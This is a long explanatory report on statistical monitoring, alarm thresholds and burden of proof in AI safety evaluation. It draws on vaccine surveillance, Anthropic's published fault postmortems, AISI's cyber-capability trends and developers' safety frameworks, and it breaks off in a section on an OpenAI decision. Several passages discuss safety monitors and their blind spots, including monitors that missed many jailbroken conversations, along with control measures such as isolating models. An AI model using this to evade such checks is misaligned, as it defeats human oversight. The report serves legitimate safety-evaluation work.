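Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built an alarm that needs no labels for new data. They worked with image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves after release, which sometimes makes a classifier collapse and give every image the same label. Their monitor flags each image on which the classifier is unsure. By definition,

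error rate = share flagged − share flagged but correct + share wrong but not flagged

Without labels, only the share flagged is known. Schirmer and colleagues therefore took the share flagged but correct from 1,000 older, labelled images and dropped the last term, which gives a lower limit:

error rate ≥ share flagged now − share flagged but correct among the labelled images

If the monitor flags 30% of new images, and 8% of the labelled images were flagged but correct, at least 22% of the new answers are wrong. The researchers put a confidence sequence around this minimum and raised an alarm when its lower end exceeded the original error rate by a clear margin, usually more than 5 percentage points.

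The lower limit is valid only if the classifier hasn't become needlessly unsure, meaning that the share of predictions flagged but correct hasn't grown by more than the share of errors that the monitor misses. Schirmer and colleagues had the true labels and confirmed that this was nearly always the case, but a developer who needs the method wouldn't have those labels and couldn't check.

On heavily distorted images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for all the self-adjusting classifiers, and it did not go off when the error rate was within the tolerance. For another family of adjustment methods, the classifier's uncertainty was too weak a signal, and the alarm failed until the researchers used a different signal.

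This monitor would be slow to detect a late deterioration because it tracks the average error since release. If a failure rate doubled from 1% to 2% after 10,000 tests, the average would need another 10,000 tests to reach 1.5%. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection is much worse than a false alarm. For such cases they suggest limiting how often false alarms occur, as CUSUM does, instead of the chance of ever having one. Their own limit on that chance was already high, at 20%.

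*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also applies e-values to language models, but to detect when a single task is failing rather than when the model has changed. A second model scores each step of an agent's work, and the e-value measures how much more likely the scores so far would be in a run that fails than in one that succeeds.

Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate these likelihoods from past runs, so Ville's inequality no longer guaranteed a limit on the false-alarm rate. On one set of questions, a monitor that relied on the inequality stopped 41% of successful runs when the limit was 40%. The researchers therefore set the alarm level from the scores of past successful runs. With the same limit, this version caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones.

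A simpler monitor may be enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes one that raises an alarm as soon as any step's score falls below a fixed threshold, set using labelled examples. On mathematics problems, the e-value monitors caught more of the wrong solutions, but the simple threshold caught them earlier, about halfway through.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the statistical method. Monitors with a fixed threshold caught nearly all harmful answers when the scores came from a safety classifier trained on the same kind of data. When the scores came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, no monitor caught more than 80% of the conversations in which people had got a model to misbehave.

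A developer could count the conversations that such a monitor flags each day and put the counts on a CUSUM chart. But the thresholds depend on new conversations resembling the labelled examples. If users start making different requests, the share of false flags may change even if the model hasn't.

Without access to a company's logs, outsiders can still test whether the model behind a service has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even at temperature 0, the model sometimes responds to such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

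The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days, using up to five of these prompts per service and collecting three answers to each prompt every day. They found lasting changes in eight services. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had started redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if answers had been stable for at least four days beforehand and the change lasted at least four days, so they identified these eight changes in retrospect. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.52 a year, so the method is practical for anyone who depends on a model. It can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one, but an outside tester could use it to decide when to repeat expensive safety tests.

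### Late data in a sequential test

Late reports also weaken sequential tests. Vaccine researchers have dealt with this problem for years because they want to find dangerous side effects before most people have been vaccinated.

Their most common method is the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). Leite (2018) reviewed 31 surveillance systems and found that 44% used its Poisson version, which compares the number of adverse events after vaccination with the number expected from past data. If there are more events than expected,

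log-likelihood ratio = expected − observed + observed × ln(observed / expected)

With CUSUM, the developer must choose in advance which rise to look for, such as from 1% to 2%, whereas MaxSPRT uses whatever rise fits the data best. Analysts set the alarm level, usually between 3 and 4, so that the chance of any false alarm during the planned surveillance is 5%. MaxSPRT can raise an alarm after only one or two events. In *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, Kulldorff and Silva (2017) examined the effect of requiring a minimum number of events first.

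*Near real‐time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data* (Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2011) describes how US researchers adapted the test during the 2009–2010 influenza season. They reduced the expected number of events to match the share of the risk period that had passed and the share of hospital data that had arrived.

Yih (2013) gives an example. Analysts expected 3.3 events in the two weeks after vaccination, a quarter of them in hospital wards and the rest in emergency departments. Only 5% of the ward data and 60% of the emergency data had arrived:

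3.3 × (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60) ≈ 1.5 expected events

If six events had appeared in the data by then, the log-likelihood ratio would be 0.9 with the unadjusted figure and 3.8 with the adjusted one. The first is far below the usual alarm level, but the second would trigger an alarm under many surveillance plans.

The same adjustment gave the estimate that, by the end of April, the developer should know of only 11 of that month's incidents. This adjustment avoids magnifying the random error in the reports.

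Greene and colleagues describe a second approach, which compares a risk period with a control period and counts events only from weeks that have passed for both. It requires no estimate of the missing share, but it leaves out the newest data.

A later US study, *Prospective influenza vaccine safety surveillance using fresh data*, used the adjusted test to monitor about 6.7 million doses of inactivated vaccine. Most analyses took place within six weeks of the latest medical visit in the data. The main analyses raised no alarm. A secondary analysis found 2.7 times the usual risk of seizures in children aged 6 to 23 months who had received a pneumococcal vaccine at the same time. The researchers said this finding needed further investigation.

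Adjusting for late data doesn't help if old data change. Most sequential tests assume that results used at earlier looks stay the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption". A developer breaks this assumption if it confirms an incident in April and reclassifies it in May. The developer should at least keep a copy of the data from each look, so it can tell a new incident from a corrected record.

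The expected count can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to delay. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) points out that MaxSPRT's real false-alarm rate can then differ from the stated 5%. The paper combines the test with empirical calibration, which measures the error using outcomes that the vaccine is believed not to cause. An AI developer could do something similar by monitoring an old model that it hasn't changed. If reported incidents per request rise for that model too, the cause is probably not the new version.

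### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic has published accounts of two periods in which users noticed a decline in its Claude models before its tests detected it. The faults affected the quality of answers, not specifically their safety, but tests could miss a decline in safety in the same way.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
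| Wrong characters appeared in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| A compiler bug affected the choice of words | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 to 12 | 9 to 18 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

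Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the fault much worse, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, about three weeks after the fault began.

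Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits relying too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change.

A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect from the overall failure rate. Suppose a model normally fails 1% of tests but fails half of those that reach the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate is only 1.4%, and the CUSUM chart described above would take about 3,000 tests to raise an alarm. If 16% are misrouted, the rate is 8.8%, and the chart would take about 75 tests. A separate chart for each type of server would reveal the fault much sooner. These charts can detect the fault only if test requests take the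 same route as users' requests.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release and promised better tools for investigating complaints.

The other three faults occurred the following spring and affected Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff began looking into complaints in early March, but again had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Each fault had a different cause and a different history with the tests:

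- Evaluations had shown that less reasoning made Claude Code slightly less capable. Anthropic accepted this in exchange for faster answers and reversed the decision after users objected.
- The loss of earlier reasoning came from a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. It passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Finding the cause took more than a week.
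- The limit on answer length had gone through several weeks of testing without any visible decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A 3% drop on one evaluation out of several could be chance, although that is less likely because it appeared in both models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately, which was reasonable because withdrawing it had little downside.

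Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It also said that more of its staff would use the same version as customers, and that changes that might make the model less capable would have a longer trial period and a gradual release. A gradual release lets the developer compare users who have the change with users who don't over the same days, so a general shift in complaints affects both groups. That would have helped here, because the three changes affected different users at different times and looked like one vague decline in the overall numbers.

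The two accounts show that a better alarm rule would not have been enough, because several of the faults hardly appeared in the evaluations. They don't show how well a CUSUM chart would have worked, since Anthropic hasn't published the daily results.

### AISI's changing trend in cyber capability

Sometimes evaluators need to judge whether a steady rise has sped up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human expert time, for a model to succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The length would grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

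Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed far above both trends. But in May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* said it was too early to tell whether this was a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

The evidence for an increase before these two models was fairly robust. The estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. METR's results on software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The range from 4.1 to 5.0 shows that no single model determines the trend, but it isn't a confidence interval, and it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the estimates of how long they take people. AISI had measured human times for only a little over a third of its tasks.

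The newest models are also too strong for the test. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this limit so it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Results from two models aren't enough to show whether the trend has become faster. If the jump was isolated, later models would improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, but if the trend is faster, the gap between new models and the old trend line would keep growing. Telling these apart requires results from several more models, as well as harder tasks, which AISI is developing. Starting a new trend line at the first surprising model would exaggerate the change, because the starting point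 would be chosen after seeing the results. A change-point search needs a higher limit than a test of a date chosen in advance for the same reason.

The speed of future progress is uncertain, but the newest models can do more than their predecessors whether or not the trend has changed. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Developers and governments can decide how to protect against these models without waiting for a new estimate of the doubling time.

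## Setting thresholds for action when results are uncertain

The paired test gave fairly good evidence that version B complies with more misuse requests than version A, but whether the developer should hold version B back also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If the extra answers are merely embarrassing, a delay may do more harm than it prevents. If they concern biological weapons, the developer might want to act on much weaker evidence.

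### The cost rule

Suppose that a developer has set a limit on risk and has to choose between responding, for example by pausing a release, and carrying on. Let p be the probability that the risk is above the limit. F is the cost of a needless response, and M is the cost of a missed change, meaning the extra harm if the developer carries on when it should have responded. The expected costs are:

expected cost of carrying on = p × M

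expected cost of responding = (1 − p) × F

Responding is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real increase in risk is 19 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of an increase passes 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Medical researchers use the same rule, which *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The rule can also be used to infer how someone weighs the two harms from the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same logic, a developer that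 won't act until danger is more likely than not implicitly treats a missed danger as no worse than a needless delay.

In this rule, p is the probability that the risk is too high given all the evidence, so it depends on what the developer believed before the test. It is not a p-value. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example in which the model refuses every test request. The example assumes even odds that the model is dangerous before the test and treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The test then has to reduce the odds of danger by a factor of 100. If a dangerous model would comply with 1% of requests and an acceptable one with 0.5%, this takes 915 refusals in a row. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

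### When the cost of a missed change is unknown or catastrophic

Developers rarely know M, but they often don't need an exact figure. If the probability of exceeding the limit is 25%, responding is right whenever M is more than three times F, so someone who puts the ratio at 10 and someone who puts it at 1,000 would both respond. If the probability is 2%, M must be more than 49 times F, and only the second person would respond. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that stakeholders also differ over the thresholds that trigger audits, because some are more willing to tolerate needless scrutiny and others more willing to tolerate missed dangers. A developer can at least publish the ratio it used.

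If M is so catastrophic that missing a change would be a million times as bad as responding needlessly, the developer should act at a probability of one in a million. No practical test can bring the probability that low, so the developer would have to respond whatever the results were. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure can't halve the odds of danger if a dangerous model fails on fewer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts. This assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often. If an acceptable model practically never failed, half as many prompts would be enough to halve the odds at that rate, which hardly changes the conclusion. Kaur argues that for such rare harms developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

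One alternative is to use a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers. Suppose, for illustration, that such attacks succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attack then cuts the odds of danger ninefold. An ordinary test for a one-in-a-thousand failure rate would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. But if the attacks also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack cuts the odds by only a third. Measuring the success rate against dangerous models requires a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a check.

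Reducing M itself may be more practical. For instance, restricting a model to a few vetted users limits how much harm a mistake can do, even if the developer learns nothing new about the model.

### Deriving a safety margin

Suppose that the limit is a compliance rate of 20% and the test has a standard error of 3 points. A model that scores 19% is below the limit, but its true rate could easily be above it. The measurement standards body JCGM (2012) gives a formula for this situation, assuming normally distributed errors and little prior information:

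probability that the true value is within the limit = Φ((limit − estimate) / standard error)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. For this probability to be 95%, the estimate has to be 1.645 standard errors below the limit:

action threshold = 20 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 15.1%

The developer should therefore act from about 15%. The distance between the threshold and the limit is the safety margin, which measurement specialists call a guard band. The cost rule determines how wide it should be:

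| M as a multiple of F | Act when the probability exceeds | Standard errors below the limit | Act from a score of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.84 | 17.5% |
| 19 | 5% | 1.64 | 15.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 13.0% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 10.7% |

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that developers compare either the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval with the limit. If the interval includes the limit, they recommend testing a larger sample. The two comparisons are very different rules, because using the average treats a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm, as in the top row of the table.

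This margin covers only noise. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), margins under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI should also allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, weak elicitation during it, and people getting around safeguards. The paper finds that developers often leave such margins out. Some of these allowances have to be set by judgement. Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw such a model later.

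The developer also has to allow for growth before the next test. If the compliance rate has been rising by one point a month and the next test is three months away, the threshold falls by another 3 points:

action threshold = 20 − 4.9 − 3 ≈ 12.1%

Some indicators grow by a constant factor instead. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows 1.56-fold in three months. A developer with a limit of 10 hours would have to act at 6.4 hours, even without allowing for noise. Testing more often reduces the margin needed for growth, if the response can also start quickly.

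### The price in false alarms

A wide margin catches more dangerous models, but it also stops more acceptable ones. This table shows how often a model would trigger a response at each of the three thresholds, with a standard error of 3 points:

| True compliance rate | Act from 20% | Act from 15.1% | Act from 12.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 5% | 25% |
| 12% | 0.4% | 15% | 49% |
| 15% | 5% | 49% | 84% |
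| 18% | 25% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% | Over 99% |

With both allowances, a model with a true rate of 12% would trigger a response about half the time, although that rate is well below the limit. ISO/IEC (2012) calls the chance of rejecting an acceptable item "producer's risk" and the chance of accepting a bad one "consumer's risk".

More data reduces the number of unnecessary responses. Four times as many independent requests would halve the standard error to 1.5 percentage points and raise the threshold, without the growth allowance, from 15.1% to 17.5%. A model with a true rate of 15% would then trigger a response 5% of the time instead of 49%, and the developer would still catch 95% of models that are exactly at the limit.

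### Alert and action thresholds

The cost rule gives a different threshold for each response, because some responses are much more disruptive than others. If missing a change is 99 times as bad as running an extra round of testing, the developer should start that testing at 13%. If it is 19 times as bad as a pause, the developer should pause at 15.1%. The lower figure is an alert threshold, which triggers further testing or review, and the higher one is an action threshold, which triggers safeguards, a pause or another disruptive response. An alert is possible only if the test is informative below the action threshold, so Gekker and colleagues recommend including tasks within a certain margin of the critical level as well as at that level.

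The developer also needs a lower threshold for ending the response than for starting it. Suppose that a model's true rate is 15%, that the developer tests it every month, and that the response starts and stops at 15%. The response would then switch on or off after about half of the tests, although the model had not changed. If the response ends only when a result is below 10%, noise alone would end it after about one test in 21. However, the lower threshold keeps safeguards on longer than necessary. If the true rate has fallen to 12%, the developer would need four more tests on average to get a result below 10%.

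*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar asymmetry for models that AI companies use internally, based on the rules that make banks hold more capital when risks build up. Controls, such as isolating a model from networks or restricting its tools, would tighten immediately if a dangerous-capability test result crossed a threshold set in advance. The basic level of control would depend on slower indicators, measured over weeks to a few quarters, and controls would relax when progress slowed. Mehta argues that developers can time their releases around a single fixed threshold, and that rules which visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government. Nobody has tried the proposal, and Mehta acknowledges the objection that its indicators are estimates built on other estimates, which could give false assurance.

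### Retesting after a bad result

Suppose that a model's true rate is exactly 20% and that it passes if it scores below 20%. It will pass half the time. If the developer allows three attempts and accepts any pass, the chance of passing is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

A safety margin reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With a threshold of 15.1%, the same model has a 5% chance of passing a single test and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

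Retesting is useful because it adds data, but discarding the earlier results is a mistake. A better rule is to average all valid runs and compare the average with a threshold based on the average's standard error. The average of three equally large tests has a standard error of 3 / √3 ≈ 1.7 points, so its threshold is 17.2%. A model that scores 20%, 19% and 14% averages 17.7% and fails, even though it would have passed on the last test alone. A model that scores 17%, 16% and 14% averages 15.7% and passes, because three tests give more assurance than one.

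Even with pooling, a developer that stops at the first pass gets extra chances. A model exactly at the limit would pass at one of three looks about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Pocock's method for repeated looks gives stricter thresholds:

| Tests so far | Act if the average of all tests is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 15.8% |
| 3 | 16.5% |

These thresholds assume that each test uses new requests. The developer should also fix the maximum number of tests in advance. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on thresholds while they design an evaluation, because disagreements are much more damaging after the results are known. Rules for retesting should be agreed at the same stage, for the same reason.

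### Regression to the mean

A retest after an unusually high result will probably be lower, even if nothing has changed. High results tend to come from high true rates and from bad luck in testing, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose that the true rates of a developer's past versions averaged 12%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the test's standard error is also 3 points. A new version scores 18%. If it resembles the earlier versions, the best estimate of its true rate is

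12 + 3² / (3² + 3²) × (18 − 12) = 15%

The expected score on a retest is therefore also 15%. If the developer added a new safeguard between the two tests and the score fell from 18% to 15%, staff might credit the safeguard, although they should expect the same fall if the safeguard did nothing. To find out whether it helped, they have to test the model with and without the safeguard on the same new requests.

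Past results can also change the decision. The score of 18% alone gives a probability of about 25% that the true rate exceeds 20%, which calls for a response if M is 19 times F. Including the results for earlier versions lowers that probability to about 1%, which is too low to call for one. JCGM describes the same way of combining a measurement with knowledge of similar items. Like partial pooling, this method can hide a real danger, so for severe harms the developer should rely on past versions only if it has good reason to think the new one resembles them.

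Regression to the mean is no excuse for discarding the high result, which still belongs in the average of all runs.

### Waiting or acting now

More data could prevent a mistake, but only up to a certain value. Even perfect information is worth no more than the expected cost of the best decision without it:

maximum value of more evidence = the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × F

If p is 25% and M is 19 times F, the expected loss is 4.75F from not responding and 0.75F from responding. The developer should respond now unless it can get better evidence for less than 0.75F, including the harm from waiting. That limit assumes a perfect test, and a real test is worth less. If no feasible test could change the decision, waiting for one is pointless, as Kaur describes for very rare harms.

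The cost of waiting depends on whether the model is already in use. Before release, waiting is itself a precaution, because nobody outside can misuse the model. After release, people remain exposed. If the harm would build up evenly over a year, two weeks without protection have an expected cost of

25% × 19F × 2/52 ≈ 0.18F

A temporary restriction that causes a smaller loss than this, such as limiting the model's tools for two weeks, is better than doing nothing while the tests run. The developer can lift it if the results are good. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so it risks the full M immediately and the case for waiting is much stronger.

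A reversible restriction can become permanent if nobody decides when to end it. When the developer introduces one, it should set a date to review it and a measured risk level below which it will lift it.

### A Bayesian network for cyber risk

The cost rule requires the probability that risk exceeds a limit, but a test produces only a score. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose linking the two with a Bayesian network. They object that companies' cyber thresholds mostly treat a model as risky above a certain capability and safe below it, without stating probabilities and often using vague terms such as "meaningful" or "significant".

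A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows showing which ones influence which. Each node has a list of possible states and a probability for each state, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence arrives about one node, the probabilities of the others change according to Bayes' theorem. The evidence can be a test result, data on past attacks or experts' estimates.

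Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information. Their example connects a model's skill with language and the quality of email filters, among other things, to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. They don't give a full set of probabilities, but a smaller invented network shows how the calculation works:

| | Expert-level messages | Ordinary messages |
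|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes them | 30% | 70% |
| Share that get past the filter | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those that people click on | 54% | 12% |
| Share that succeed | 10.8% | 1.2% |

The click rates come from an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, in which a largely automated AI system did as well as human experts and far better than ordinary phishing. The other numbers are invented. Overall, 4.1% of messages would succeed. If the limit is 5%, the probability of exceeding it is 30%, because only a model that writes expert-level messages would exceed it.

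Now suppose the model passes a writing test that 80% of expert-level models and 20% of ordinary ones pass. The probability that it writes expert-level messages rises from 30% to 63%, and so does the probability that the risk is above the limit. A developer for whom M equals F would now act. If better filters let through 8% of expert-level messages instead of 20%, 4.3% of those messages would succeed, and the risk would be below the limit for either kind of model. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to find which factors matter most and to set intermediate thresholds for them.

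The 80% and 20% are the hardest numbers to obtain. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities, and they have built only small "toy" networks. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. The network also needs regular updates as attackers and defenders adapt. For now, its main advantage is that critics can see each assumption and check whether changing it would change the decision. It can't determine how much risk is tolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

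### Who has to prove what

Version C complied with the same number of requests as version A, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −2 to 2 points. The developer can't release version C if it has to show that compliance rose by less than one point, but it can if critics have to show that compliance rose. The dispute over the burden of proof is about whether a developer should be allowed to release a model when the evidence is inconclusive.

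Raman and colleagues want developers to prevent severe harms and to err on the side of safety when data are limited. Kaur points to medicine, where drugs were once approved as safe because small trials had found no side effects. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators began to require trials large enough to support a claim of safety. Jackson and colleagues add that the people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks mostly haven't chosen the risk and can do little to change it. A developer suffers much of the harm from a needless delay but only part of the harm from a missed danger, so it has an incentive to set the ratio of M to F too low.

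People who want evidence of harm before accepting burdensome limits argue that a capability isn't the same as a danger. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, partly to avoid holding back useful models that pose no catastrophic risk. Mehta also warns that only large companies may be able to afford to comply with strict rules, and that some work may continue in secret. For very rare harms, requiring developers to prove safety with benchmarks would amount to a ban, because no feasible benchmark could provide that proof.

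Demanding evidence of harm before acting is also a weak test, because a dangerous technology can go years without causing any. If a technology had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. Raman and colleagues also object to judging a new model only by how much risk it adds to that of existing models. Each model could then be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, while the total risk kept growing.

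Under the cost rule, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. If missing a danger would be 19 times as bad as responding needlessly, and the developer has no idea whether the risk is above the limit, it should respond until it has evidence of safety. If a needless response would be worse and the harm from a missed danger would be easy to reverse, critics should have to produce evidence first. It is therefore reasonable to demand proof of safety before a company publishes the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not before it makes a small change to a chatbot's tone. In the many cases between these two, people will still disagree about how likely the danger is and how much harm it would do.

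## How developers' safety frameworks treat uncertain results

Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities the developers consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. The main frameworks mostly name the people who decide and leave them to weigh the evidence. They do very little to set a safety margin, a rule for retesting or the probability of danger at which to act, although a framework would be the natural place to do so.

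Three of the main texts come from companies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026, in force since July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A fourth is the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | What triggers an assessment | Who decides | Statistical rule |
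|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, and extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a large jump in ability, or a major change in how people can use a model | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | None |
| Google DeepMind | Regular early-warning tests, more frequent if progress speeds up | A corporate governance body | None |
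| EU code | Release, trigger points during development, and usually every six months for the most capable models | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Lists sample size, significance and power as marks of a sound test, but sets no levels |

The word "significantly" in Anthropic's row has no statistical meaning. The policy doesn't specify how much more capable a model must be, or how sure the company must be of the difference.

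OpenAI may soon change its framework. In May 2026, it called the framework the foundation of its approach and published a second one explaining how its practices fit the EU code and California law. Axios reported that by August the company was planning to rewrite its safety rules.

### Buffers in computing power and months

The earliest frameworks relied more on numerical rules. They timed tests by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. If a developer triples its computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training.

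Anthropic's first policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times its effective compute to reach a dangerous ability. A model that only just avoided the warning could then grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times its new compute to reach that ability, so the sixfold buffer covered growth between tests plus a small allowance for error.

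In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, and that the tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind, so staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts. In October 2024 the company dropped the buffer. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to test well.

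Version 3.4 no longer mentions effective compute as a trigger, only a fixed interval and the arrival of more capable models. A fixed interval provides less protection when progress speeds up. In an example from the policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year at the normal pace and 81-fold at double the pace. Over six months, that is a threefold increase at the normal pace and a ninefold increase at double the pace, and the ninefold increase would have used up the old buffer. The extra analysis for more capable models is meant to fill this gap, but it starts only once Anthropic has determined that a model is more capable.

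### Acting because danger can't be ruled out

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* remained cautious after dropping the numbers. It allowed the company to keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the dangerous level. If the company was in doubt, it had to add protection, so the burden of proof was on showing safety, as in a non-inferiority test.

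In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, stricter controls that include filters to block help with biological weapons and better protection against theft of the model. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, as it had for earlier models, though it hadn't established that Opus 4 did need them. One piece of evidence was a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who could use Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this 2.5-fold improvement too close to its level of concern to dismiss.

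This decision was easy when judged by the harm each mistake could do, because the filters mainly inconvenience some biologists, whereas a missed danger could be catastrophic. Anthropic could also relax the safeguards if later evidence was reassuring.

Google DeepMind applies the same caution by setting two levels. A model should reach the alert threshold on the company's early-warning tests before it reaches the critical level, and the company can lower the threshold if progress makes the gap too small. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar first stage, in which a score above an "indicator threshold" means only that a model may have a dangerous ability. OpenAI's advisory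 group then either treats the model as having that ability or asks for deeper tests.

The EU code is the most explicit about what a margin has to cover. Besides the allowances described earlier, its examples include how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. To account for this, a company would keep a record of its past judgements and widen its margin if they had often been too optimistic. The code gives no formula for widening the margin and sets no minimum width.

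### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a harder decision in August 2026. Its framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

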